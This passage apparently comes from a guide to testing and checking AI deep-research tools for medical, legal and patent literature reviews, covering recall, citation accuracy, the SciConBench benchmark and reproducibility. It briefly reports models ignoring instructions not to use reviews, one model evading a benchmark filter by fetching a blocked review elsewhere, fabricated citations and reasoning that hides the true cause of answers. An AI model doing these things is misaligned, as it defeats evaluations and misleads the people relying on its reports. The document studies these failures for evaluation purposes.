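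*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, includes a comparison of this kind outside medicine. For six companies that had not submitted reports, the researchers searched public documents themselves and had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 search the same kinds of source separately. Of the 100 indicators for each company, the agent on average missed information that the people had found on 8 and found additional information on 13. The indicators with additional information outnumbered those with missed information for five companies, and the two counts were equal for the sixth, Alibaba.

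People did better on questions about how companies build their models, which Wan and colleagues think is because the answers required reading a few long documents closely. The agent did better on how people use the models and what rules apply, where the information was scattered over many pages. People's errors were mostly things they missed, while the agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. Nobody estimated how much information neither search found. Still, this is good evidence for combining the two searches and against assuming that the human search is always more complete.

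Librarians' searches also differ from each other. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies* compares conventional MEDLINE searches with searches that two other librarians built using a word-frequency tool. The conventional searches usually did better, but in one review the conventional search found 58% of the relevant records, while the two librarians using the tool found 84% and 39%.

Published reviews also miss studies, so they are an imperfect standard. Of the 16 eligible studies that Elicit found on breast reconstruction, four were missing from the Cochrane review. Lau and Golder calculate that the original search had a recall of 91%, but they could count only studies that either Elicit or the original search had found. If Elicit's 16 are typical of all eligible studies, the true figure is closer to 75%, though this estimate is rough because the sample is so small.

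### A random sample of the rejected records

If the system lists the records it rejected, a reviewer can read a random sample of them. Suppose an agent keeps 40 relevant studies and rejects 10,000 records. Even if a random sample of 300 rejects contains nothing relevant, the agent could still have missed many relevant studies.

If a share $p$ of the rejects is relevant, the chance that 300 random ones include none is about $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%:

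$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

So the sample rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 1%. One per cent of 10,000 is 100 studies, and if the agent missed that many, its recall is 40/140, or about 29%. The sample is also consistent with a recall of 100%.

To show recall of at least 95%, the reviewer has to rule out three missing studies, because 40/43 is only 93%. If three relevant studies are among the rejects and she reads a random fraction $f$ of them, she misses all three with a probability of about $(1-f)^3$. To lower this probability to 5%, she needs an $f$ of about 0.63, which means reading about 6,300 rejects without finding a relevant one. At 30 seconds each, that takes more than 50 hours. An agent that screens as well as otto-SR would leave only one or two relevant studies among the rejects, but nobody could confirm that by random sampling in a reasonable amount of time.

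The reviewer can check far fewer rejected studies when many studies are relevant. With 400 relevant studies kept instead of 40, the reviewer would only need to rule out 22 missing ones, and it would be enough to check about 1,300 rejected studies and find none that were relevant. Random sampling is therefore close to useless for narrow topics, though it suits broad ones.

A reviewer can also check the records that the system almost kept, where errors are most likely. *Enhancing Evidence Synthesis Efficiency* (Hu, Tomini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,000 citations about measles. The system sent a record to a person when the model reported low confidence or two agents disagreed. Depending on the model and the settings, sensitivity was 84–89% without human review and 86–95% with it. Checking these records finds more missed studies per hour than random sampling, but it can't catch mistakes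 that the agents made confidently and agreed on. The reviewer also can't extrapolate the error rate to all the rejected records, because the ones she read weren't typical of them.

Neither kind of sample can reveal studies that the search never retrieved. Many deep-research products also don't provide a list of rejected records, so teams using them have to rely on the other tests.

### When to stop reading

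Teams make a similar calculation when software ranks records by likely relevance and people read from the top. Many use a simple rule, such as reading a fixed number of records or stopping after a long run of irrelevant ones. Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues took the first 50 results from each query so that everyone would stop at the same point. This made the procedure easy to repeat, but for some queries they were still finding eligible trials when they reached the limit.

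With a statistical stopping rule, the team first sets a recall target, such as 95%. It reads the ranked list until relevant records become rare, then draws records at random from the rest. After each batch, it calculates the probability of finding so few relevant records if recall were still below the target, and it stops when that probability falls below a threshold such as 5%. Cruz and colleagues describe such rules as a trade-off between extra effort and the risk of missing records. The example with 6,300 rejects shows how bad that trade-off can be when there are few relevant studies.

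Even a good stopping rule covers only the records that the search retrieved. If the search retrieved 60% of the relevant studies and the team stops screening after finding 95% of those, overall recall is 57%. Readers can easily mistake "we screened to 95% recall" in a report for a claim about overall recall.

### How much current tools find

Several groups have compared AI search tools with published reviews or expert searches. *A test-and-learn program to advance information retrieval methods with Artificial Intelligence* (Featherstone, 2026) reports work by librarians at Canada's Drug Agency, which advises the country's health systems. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* covers one question about dental implants. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven deep-research agents the topics of 72 well-known surveys of language-model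 research and counted how many of the papers cited in those surveys the agents found.

| Source | Search tested | Standard | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Featherstone | Database searches with Microsoft Copilot | Six agency projects | 24% (librarians: 99%) |
| Lau and Golder | Elicit | Four published reviews | 39.5% (original searches: 94.5%) |
| Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues | Elicit, SciSpace and Scite together | 32 trials in a guideline review | 56% |
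| *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* | ChatGPT deep research | 23 articles from a manual search | 48% |
| Liu and colleagues | One chatbot answer | 20 Cochrane reviews | 39% on average, 63% for GPT-5.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Best of seven deep-research agents | Papers cited in 72 surveys | 21% |

These numbers may understate what current tools can find. Several of the tools tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's are surely better. The chatbot test is the most recent, but it used ordinary chat rather than the deep-research modes, which search for longer. TaxoBench is also a harsh standard, because survey authors choose which papers to cite, and an agent that cites different ones may have found equally good work. However, a re-test with three current agents still reached only 25%, and the agents improved mainly by listing more papers,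 which lowered their precision.

Answers miss relevant studies partly because they are short. GPT-5.5 cited about 16 studies per answer and Gemini 3.1 Pro about four, and Liu and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in recall. A report that cites 15 studies cannot cover all the studies in a review that includes 50. A user who cares about recall should therefore ask for a full list of the relevant studies and check that list rather than the references in the finished prose.

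Iterative search looks promising. In *Why I Think Academic Deep Research*, the librarian Tay (2025) attributes the better results of these tools to repeated queries, a mix of keyword and meaning-based search, citation chasing and a language model that judges each result. In his experience, though not in a controlled test, one such tool, Undermind, was clearly better than tools that search once. He warns that this way of searching may have unknown biases. The TrialMind results described earlier also suggest that a system designed for clinical evidence can do much better than most of the systems in the table.

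In the dental study, ChatGPT took 19 minutes to do work that took the two human reviewers 13 and 15 hours, but two of the 13 articles it included were irrelevant or didn't exist.

Tests against published reviews may overstate how well an agent would search on a new question, because the agent can find the review and copy its reference list, and a new question has no such list. In TaxoBench, agents retrieved the survey they were supposed to reconstruct in 119 of 504 runs. Liu and colleagues told Claude not to use reviews, but it still mentioned a Cochrane review in 27.5% of its answers.

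Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues therefore want tests on reviews that are still under way. Canada's Drug Agency has planned such a test of its new tool for searching government and agency websites. Two librarians will search for the same project, one with the tool and one without, and the review will use only the results of the search without the tool. Other teams could easily copy this design because poor results from the tool can't harm the review.

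Missing many studies doesn't always change the answer. Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues repeated their meta-analysis of mometasone, a nasal spray for hay fever, using only the trials the AI platforms found. For nasal symptoms in seasonal allergy, the average improvement on the symptom score was 0.98 points with 8 trials and 0.95 with all 17. But for year-round allergy, the platforms found only one of three trials, and the estimate moved from 1.70 to 2.40 points, with very wide uncertainty around both. Missing studies is most dangerous when few exist or when the missing ones differ from the rest.

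Performance also varied a lot by topic. The same platforms found every trial of two other allergy treatments, but only 17 of 48 observational studies of diabetes as a risk factor for tuberculosis. A tool's average recall therefore poorly predicts its recall on a new question, so each team has to test its own search.

### Sources the system can't reach

Some studies won't turn up whatever query the system writes. Nine of the 32 mometasone trials existed only as results in trial registries. The AI platforms found none of these, though they found 18 of the 21 full papers that had a DOI, the standard identifier for published articles. Companies and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, so a search limited to journals can make a drug look better than it is.

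A search can also miss studies in subscription databases. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a review system that can't search Scopus, Web of Science or IEEE Xplore, and tells the user so when she asks for them. Many systems are probably less open about this. Paywalls can also leave a system with only an abstract to judge. The review *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* used Elicit, which lacked the full text of ten out of 20 candidate records. Six of those ten looked potentially relevant, so a researcher had to retrieve and read them. None met all the criteria, but nobody could have known that from the abstracts.

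Better access would solve only part of the problem, because most of the studies that Elicit missed in Lau and Golder's test were in its own index. AI tools also sometimes find material that the usual medical databases lack, such as the four fertility trials.

The practical remedy is to list the sources the system could search, compare them with the sources the question requires, and search the missing ones separately. For a drug review, this nearly always means searching the trial registries. The extra searching can be slow, and for one type of report the Canadian librarians spend about 12.5 hours checking as many as 79 websites by hand. Seeds help show which sources are missing if they include an unpublished trial and a paywalled paper, because a search tested only with open-access seeds will pass even when the system can't reach anything else.

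### Patent and legal search

Recall matters as much in patent search as in medicine, but average recall is less useful when one document can decide a case. A patent attorney can test an agent on past cases in which an examiner or a court rejected a patent because of an earlier document. She gives the agent each patent, blocks its access to the decision, and counts how often it finds the document. Even if it succeeds in 20 out of 20 cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

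Citation chasing works well for patents because examiners record the earlier documents they relied on. Deciding when to stop searching is harder to justify. Verberne and colleagues give "a reasonable number of documents returned by a Boolean query" as an example of a stopping criterion in patent search. A reasonable number of results keeps the reading manageable, but it is not evidence that the search is complete.

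Lawyers usually care more about precision and up-to-date results, so the most useful seed for them is a recent decision that changed the law. An agent that finds the famous older case but misses the one that overruled it has failed, even if the rest of its list is good. Following citations forward in time therefore matters most here. Legal databases offer citators, which list later decisions that cite a case and flag those that overrule it.

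Access to sources may be a bigger obstacle in law than in medicine. UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching* summarises a 2025 study of five chatbots by Friesen and Roy. The chatbots rarely retrieved case law or paywalled sources, and their answers to legal questions were more likely to cite blogs and professional websites.

E-discovery is different because the law may require a party to hand over all the relevant documents it can reasonably find. There are usually many of these, so random sampling works well. Suppose software keeps 50,000 relevant e-mails and rejects 900,000, and lawyers read 1,500 random rejects without finding a relevant one. They can then be 95% confident that at most about 0.2% of the rejects, or 1,800 e-mails, are relevant, and so that recall (the share of relevant e-mails the software kept) is at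 least 96%. That may well satisfy a court, although the missed e-mails could include one that would have decided the case.

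## Checking the report's sources and conclusions

Even a complete search can end in a misleading report, because the system still has to describe what it found and draw a conclusion from it. Suppose the geriatrician's report on blood thinners includes the sentence "Direct oral anticoagulants cause less major bleeding than warfarin in people over 75", with a reference. She can check it in four steps:

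1. She looks up the reference to make sure the paper exists.
2. She compares the paper with the sentence. If the trial tested only apixaban, it can't support a claim about all four drugs.
3. She looks for evidence on the other side. In the main trial of dabigatran, for example, patients aged 75 or over had no fewer major bleeds on the higher dose than on warfarin.
4. She asks whether the sentence is too confident. The figures for this age group come from subgroups of larger trials, and the drugs differ, so a flat "cause less" is probably too strong.

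An assistant or a simple program can do the first step, but the last requires someone who knows how to weigh trials. Systems have also improved most on the first step, so a report can now pass that check and still fail the others.

### Whether the source exists

Wong and colleagues collected several measurements from 2025. In a test on a dermatology review, evaluators could identify about 95% of the references from OpenAI's Deep Research, and about 70% were correct in every detail. Google's product (running on Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Perplexity's did much worse, with fake authors or titles in 47–50% of their references. In another study, the citation precision of OpenAI's product and xAI's Grok 3 was above 90%, but still clearly below that of human reviewers.

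Such figures go out of date quickly, and journals take a long time to publish them. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, report that 70% of the citations ChatGPT gave them did not exist. The article appeared in October 2026, but the librarians had collected the answers in August and September 2024, mostly from free versions of the chat tools that no longer exist.

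The best newer measurement comes from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), which tested the web links in answers from ten systems. It counted a link as invented if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3–13% of links were invented, depending on the system. OpenAI's Deep Research was near the bottom at 3.5%, and Google's, again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, was at the top with 13.3%. The true rates could be lower, because some of these pages may have existed without being archived.

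Medicine was among the worst fields for dead links. In a separate test of ordinary search modes on questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's medical links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of those pages had probably existed once, but readers can't use the dead links to check a claim.

Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests each link, and let them correct their own answers. The share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for all three. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, so a person still has to open some of them.

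Developers can also make invented references almost impossible. The librarian Aaron Tay describes one method in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*. The software gives each retrieved passage an identification number, and the model writes only that number where a citation belongs. Ordinary code then replaces the number with the full reference from the database. If the model makes up a number, the software finds no match and flags the error. Tay thinks many academic search tools do something like this, which would explain why they almost never invent references. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested advice about surgery for a birth defect and found that all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were real, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were fabricated.

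The risk of invented references seems to rise with the length of the list. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on four cardiology topics, found no invented references when the researchers asked for up to ten. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%, all after the eleventh place. A user who asks for a full list of studies to improve recall should therefore check the end of the list with particular care.

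A working link is also weak evidence that a reference is correct. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025) found that some of the system's references gave a real article a subtly altered title, and others credited fictitious articles to real researchers. The checker should compare the title, authors and year with the database record, which takes about a minute.

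### Two cases in which nobody checked

Lawyers have suffered the most from not taking a minute to check a citation. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the judge ordered him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, and so did a later filing.

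In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In October she also awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the problem. The duty to verify came from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes lawyers answerable for the legal basis of what they file, and from an earlier appeal ruling that they must read the authorities they rely on. The judge objected to the refusal to verify the AI's output, not to the use of AI for research and writing.

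Similar errors have appeared in many other cases, though the penalty in this one was unusual. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, which lists about 1,600 court documents from 35 countries that contain AI errors of this kind. The database relies on people to send in cases, so the true number is probably higher.

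Consultants have made the same mistake. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review it had commissioned from Deloitte, for about A$440,000, of the computer system that applies penalties to jobseekers on welfare. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version in October disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and the firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. No court rule applied to Deloitte, and its duty of care came mainly from its contract with the government. The government said that the recommendations still stood, which may be true, but readers of the first version could not tell which findings rested on real sources.

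### Whether the source supports the claim

Citing a real source that doesn't support the sentence is more common than citing a fabricated one, and harder to catch. In the dermatology test, nearly all of the references from OpenAI's Deep Research existed, but more than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in reports by 14 models. Their software split each report into sentences and fetched the web page each sentence cited. Another language model then judged whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

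Searching more made the results worse. This is how often the cited page supported the claim when the researchers let two models make more searches and page visits:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models get worse at matching claims to sources as they gather more material. That is plausible, but the scoring probably exaggerates the decline. The software checked each claim against one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined two papers could fail against both, and longer searches probably produce more such sentences. It also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. And if a page didn't mention a fact, the claim failed even if it was true. A figure of 17% therefore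 means that a reader who clicked on a citation would usually not find the claim there, but it doesn't mean that 83% of the report was wrong.

Newer models will probably do better, but the results fit Tay's 2025 estimate that even the best tools' citations supported only about 80% of the claims they were attached to.

Readers who don't know the field rarely notice such errors. When Ong and colleagues had OpenAI's Deep Research write a review on using eye scans to detect disease elsewhere in the body, non-experts struggled to tell it from a human-written article. Experts thought it was sound on the whole, but found descriptions of trials that never took place and a false claim that regulators had approved no AI devices in the field. The tests date from February and March 2025, but the difference between the two groups of readers probably matters more than the number of errors.

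The review also cited other reviews for findings from individual studies, apparently without drawing on the studies themselves. Human authors often do this too, and it can spread another author's mistakes. The checker should therefore open the original study, find the relevant passage, and compare the patients, treatment, outcome and number with those in the review's sentence. An abstract is often not enough, especially for claims about side effects or subgroups.

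### Whether the report leaves out contrary evidence

A report can be one-sided even if every citation in it is accurate. If the geriatrician's sentence about bleeding mentioned only apixaban, it would pass the second check, but a reader choosing between the drugs would not learn about dabigatran. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to citation checking in general. A cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and some of the most important claims combine several sources and have no citation.

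Even specialists struggle to find what a report left out. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level researchers to verify claims from AI reports on questions the researchers had proposed in their own specialties, where each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. The team hid some claims with known answers among the others, and made most of these by inserting a realistic error into a sentence, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

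That is worse than it looks, because there were about four false claims for every true one. If the scoring only separated true claims from false ones, a person who rejected every claim without reading it would have been right about 80% of the time. The specialists presumably accepted many false claims. They had a reason to be careful, since they knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them. But each had to check 40 claims per report, and Huang and colleagues note that one difficult claim can take hours.

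A reader can't spend hours checking every sentence, but she can do so for the main conclusion. She can write down the opposite conclusion and search for studies that support it, or have a second system do this without showing it the report. She can also check whether the latest clinical guideline on the subject cites a trial that the report does not mention. If this search for opposing evidence turns up a study that the system found and then dropped, she should find out why. If the system never found the study, its search failed, and the earlier tests of recall are better at detecting that.

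### Whether the stated certainty is right

Reviewers grade how certain a body of evidence is, and the grade often matters as much as the finding. "Drug A reduces strokes" and "drug A may reduce strokes, but the trials were small and poorly run" can lead to different prescriptions. In Cochrane reviews, the wording follows the grade, so "may" usually indicates low certainty.

Language models often miss this distinction. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the DASH diet, which people follow to lower their blood pressure. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed the diet to be a powerful way to prevent heart disease. The Cochrane review found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and rated the evidence as low to very low in certainty. The model could have overstated the evidence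 in this way even if all its sources were real.

To check how certain a conclusion is, the reader needs to know how many studies are behind it, how large they were, how well they were run and whether they agree. A report seldom provides all of this, so she may have to ask the system for a table of the studies, and check the table too. It also helps to underline words such as "proven", "significant" and "consistently" in the draft, and ask which study justifies each one.

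### SciConBench, a test of conclusions

The DASH example comes from SciConBench, the most thorough test so far of whether AI systems reach the right conclusions about medical evidence. In October 2026 it contained 9,214 questions, each based on the stated objectives of a Cochrane review. A system has to search the web and write a one-paragraph answer, which is scored against the review.

Jung and colleagues wanted to test whether systems could draw a conclusion from the evidence rather than copy it from the Cochrane review, so in the main version of the test, their software removes the review from the search results, along with anything that has "Cochrane" in its title or was published after the review. Without this filter, systems looked for the answer quite actively. For most systems, the filter removed at least one result from 50–82% of Google searches. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got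 around an early version of the filter by recalling a review's identifier and requesting the article from another database.

The scoring software splits both texts into single facts. A language model then labels each fact in the system's answer as supported by the review, contradicted by it or not supported, and checks which of the facts in the reviewers' own conclusion appear in the answer. If an answer contains $n$ facts, of which $S$ are supported and $C$ contradicted, its precision is

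$$P = \frac{S}{n}\left(1 - \frac{C}{n}\right)$$

Recall, $R$, is the share of the reviewers' facts that the answer covers. The final score, called F1, combines the two and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, of which 6 are supported, 1 is contradicted and 3 are unsupported. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If it covers 4 of the 8 facts in the reviewers' conclusion, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.52.

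The example also shows that the formula penalizes contradictions too lightly. Contradicting the review, rather than making a claim it merely doesn't support, lowers this answer's precision by only 0.06, from 0.60 to 0.54. Losing one supported claim would lower it by 0.09, from 0.54 to 0.45, yet a doctor would usually mind a reversed finding far more than a missing detail.

An F1 of 0.52 happens to be about the best that any of the tested products achieved:

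| System | Cochrane review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | Blocked | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| gpt-6.1-sol (OpenAI) | Blocked | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.411 |
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | Available | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 |
| OpenEvidence | Available | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 |
| Google AI Overview | Available | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 |
| Google AI Mode | Available | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 |

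The first version of the test used 268 recent reviews, and o3-deep-research scored highest of the eight systems with the reviews blocked. The gpt-6.1-sol result is from September 2026 and used a different set of 185 reviews, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the difference probably reflects real progress. The other six new models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 0.30–0.32. Stronger models have appeared since then.

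The results for the consumer products matter because doctors and patients use them. Half of OpenEvidence's answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review, as did 56–59% of answers from Google's two products. OpenEvidence's answers contained about 28 facts each, and only 3% of all its facts contradicted the review. At that rate, more than half of answers this long would contain a contradiction if contradictions were spread randomly across facts. The more serious problem is that OpenEvidence covered only about half of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions, although it had access to the reviews. It invented no references in either of the citation tests described above, so real citations are little guarantee that an answer is accurate or complete.

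Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 runs to find where they went wrong. In 18, the system failed at synthesis, or drawing a conclusion from what it had found. Some systems turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment worked, even after they had retrieved the Cochrane review itself. Others reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Only 6 runs had problems finding or choosing sources. The sample is small, but it suggests that a team can test its search carefully and still get a bad conclusion.

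### How far to trust the scores

SciConBench treats the Cochrane review as the truth, but the tests of Elicit and otto-SR showed that Cochrane reviews also miss studies. A system that found a new trial and drew a better conclusion would lose points. "Not supported" also covers true statements that the review doesn't mention, so a precision of 0.58 doesn't mean that 42% of an answer is false.

Even some of the contradictions are debatable. In one example from Jung and colleagues, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials, including STICH and STICH II, had found no significant benefit from early open surgery for a brain haemorrhage. Jung and colleagues classify this as a reversed finding because the Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. But the statement is accurate for the two named trials, and the review's conclusion was about clot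 surgery in general. A surgeon would call the answer incomplete and perhaps misleading, but might not call it false.

Doctors disagreed about such cases too. Two of them labelled a sample of facts, and a third settled disputes. For precision, the two gave the same label 69% of the time, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only moderate at 0.52. For recall, their kappa was 0.66. The model that did the scoring agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a doctor, but small differences between systems' scores mean little.

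Blocking the reviews makes the test fairer but less realistic. A clinician with one of these questions would look for a Cochrane review first, and a system that finds one and reports it correctly has done well. The filter also blocks any web page that mentions Cochrane, including many other good reviews that use Cochrane's methods. It blocked only about 1–7% of the pages that most systems tried to open, so this probably lowered the scores only a little. The scores with the reviews available are the better guide to everyday clinical use, while blocking the reviews gives a better idea of how systems would handle questions that nobody has reviewed yet.

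There is no human score for comparison. When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers, they scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring works, but not how well a doctor with a few hours and a search engine would do. She might well score below 0.52, but she would know which parts of her answer she was unsure of.

### An attempt to make the appraisal visible

If most errors arise when a system weighs the evidence, it would help to see how it did so. DeepER-Med attempts this by letting users inspect and adjust the criteria it uses to screen studies. A language model may fill a gap from its own knowledge only if the system finds no good evidence, and what it writes stays in the answer only if a later search finds a source for it. A reader who doubts the conclusion can in principle trace it back to one sub-question and the studies behind it.

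Eleven experts compared DeepER-Med with OpenAI's Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google's Deep Search on 100 questions from their own research, without knowing which system had written which answer. They rated DeepER-Med's answer as highly accurate on 77 questions, compared with 69 for the best of the others, and its references as highly relevant on 81, compared with 59. They rated its answer best or joint best on 60 questions.

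DeepER-Med's advantage in accuracy is modest, and the comparison may have favoured it. The raters belonged to the project, and Wang and colleagues had rewritten all the answers in DeepER-Med's format before the rating. Wang and colleagues also report failures that visible criteria did not prevent. DeepER-Med sometimes listed relevant studies without working out how they fitted together, and sometimes gave older, highly cited studies too much weight relative to newer ones. Most importantly, nobody tested whether readers who could inspect the appraisal caught more errors than readers who couldn't. The design is sensible, and a clinician should prefer it to a system that hides its criteria, but the clinician still has to do the checking.

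### How much checking is worth the time

The doctors who labelled facts for SciConBench took about 6 minutes per fact. At that rate, a report with 100 facts takes 10 hours to check. The check may take longer in practice, because the doctors already had the right Cochrane review, while a reader of a new report has to find and open each source. A specialist who could have written the report in eight hours would lose time by delegating it and then checking everything.

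Few people will check everything, and for most reports they don't need to. Wong and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure for clinicians. They first make sure that the citations come from authoritative sources, then audit the statements that would most affect patient care against the original papers, and finally read the whole for contradictions and overconfidence. For a report with 100 facts, a reader might divide her time like this:

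| Type of claim | Number | How many to check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion depends on it | 15 | All | 1.5 hours |
| Other results and numbers | 35 | 10 at random | 1 hour |
| Background | 50 | 5 at random | 0.5 hours |

The total is three hours, so our specialist still saves nearly five. The random samples serve only as a warning, because even if all ten results sampled from the other 35 are correct, up to seven of the 35 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. If one of the ten is wrong, she should check the remaining 25. If several are wrong, it is probably quicker to discard the report and keep its list of sources.

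Within the first group, she should start with claims that would reverse the decision if false and any number that looks surprisingly good. She should also check claims without a citation early, because they have no link to a source. General statements about how common a disease is can usually wait.

AI can shorten the work further. In a later part of their study, Huang and colleagues had the specialists review verdicts from AI agents, with reasons and evidence attached, instead of checking each claim from scratch. Over four rounds with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy on the claims with known answers rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of this gain surely came from agents that were right more often, and an expert who accepts verdicts too easily will repeat the agents' mistakes. But the result suggests a good way to use expert time, in which a second system collects the passages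 for and against each important claim and the expert decides which side is right.

Wong and colleagues expect the net saving to come less from full automation than from faster early searching, which leaves people with less to verify. That seems right for high-stakes work. For a quick briefing that nobody will act on directly, checking five or ten claims may be enough, and the saving is large.

Lawyers have less freedom to choose which sources to check. A US appeals court recently fined two lawyers $15,000 each for filings with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that the court held that a lawyer should have personally "read and verified" every citation in a filing. At ten minutes per case, a brief citing 60 cases would therefore take ten hours to check, and the lawyer could reduce that time only by citing fewer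 cases.

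## Recording the work so that others can check it

A geriatrician may be satisfied after testing the search and checking the report, but a guideline panel that relies on her work did not watch her do it, so it needs a record. Developers often call their systems transparent, which can mean four different things, and most systems provide only some of them.

### Four kinds of transparency

Suppose the panel questions her report on blood thinners. What it can find out depends on what it asks:

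| The panel wants to | What it needs | What current products provide |
|---|---|---|
| See the sources | Links to the papers behind the report | Usually, though a link may not support its sentence |
| See the steps | Every query, what it returned and what the system opened | Partly, since an activity history rarely lists everything the search found |
| Know the reasons for decisions | Why the system dropped a trial or stopped searching | An explanation that may not be the true one |
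| Repeat the work | A second run that gives the same result | Hardly at all |

Experimental systems in healthcare show a similar pattern. Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, found nine agent systems that offered some form of explanation. All nine gave text explanations, typically showing the reasoning at each step, and most also linked to the evidence they had retrieved. Few measured which features of the input had influenced the model.

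Readers can easily mistake the reasoning a language model displays for the cause of its decision. The model writes its reasoning the same way it writes its answer, one piece of text at a time. That reasoning can affect what the model writes next, but the model can also use information it never mentions. For example, it might exclude a trial of dabigatran because the abstract came late in a very long input, but write that it excluded the trial because the patients were too young.

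In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models chose "A" more often as a result, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Instead, they gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. Newer models also produce their reasoning as text, and it may also be incomplete.

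A stated reason is still useful because a person can check whether it is true of the paper. She can also test whether it influenced the decision by changing that detail in the abstract and running the system again. If the stated reason for rejecting a trial is that its patients were too young, and the system still rejects it when their age is changed to 80, age probably wasn't the reason.

### Asking the same question again

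Researchers usually measure how far two runs agree by dividing the number of sources they share by the number of different sources in both:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two reports cite 20 sources each and have 10 in common, they cite 30 different sources between them, so the overlap is 10/30, or 33%.

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep-research system the same question about cybersecurity ten times on one day in April 2026. A typical report cited 79 links, and the median overlap between two reports was just over 1%, or one or two shared links. The overlap in the people, organisations, products and other things they named was 12%, with about 35 of the roughly 160 names in each report shared.

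Other tests have found more agreement. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) ran several research tools twice each, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites that AI search engines cited when given the same query repeatedly.

| Source | System | What it compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pykälä and Kaski | Google Deep Research | Links | 1% |
| *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* | Perplexity | Sources | 12% |
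| | You.com | Sources | 18% |
| | ChatGPT | Sources | 25% |
| | Consensus | Sources | 28% |
| *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* | Gemini | Websites | About 30% |
| | SearchGPT | Websites | About 40% |
| | Perplexity | Websites | About 50% |

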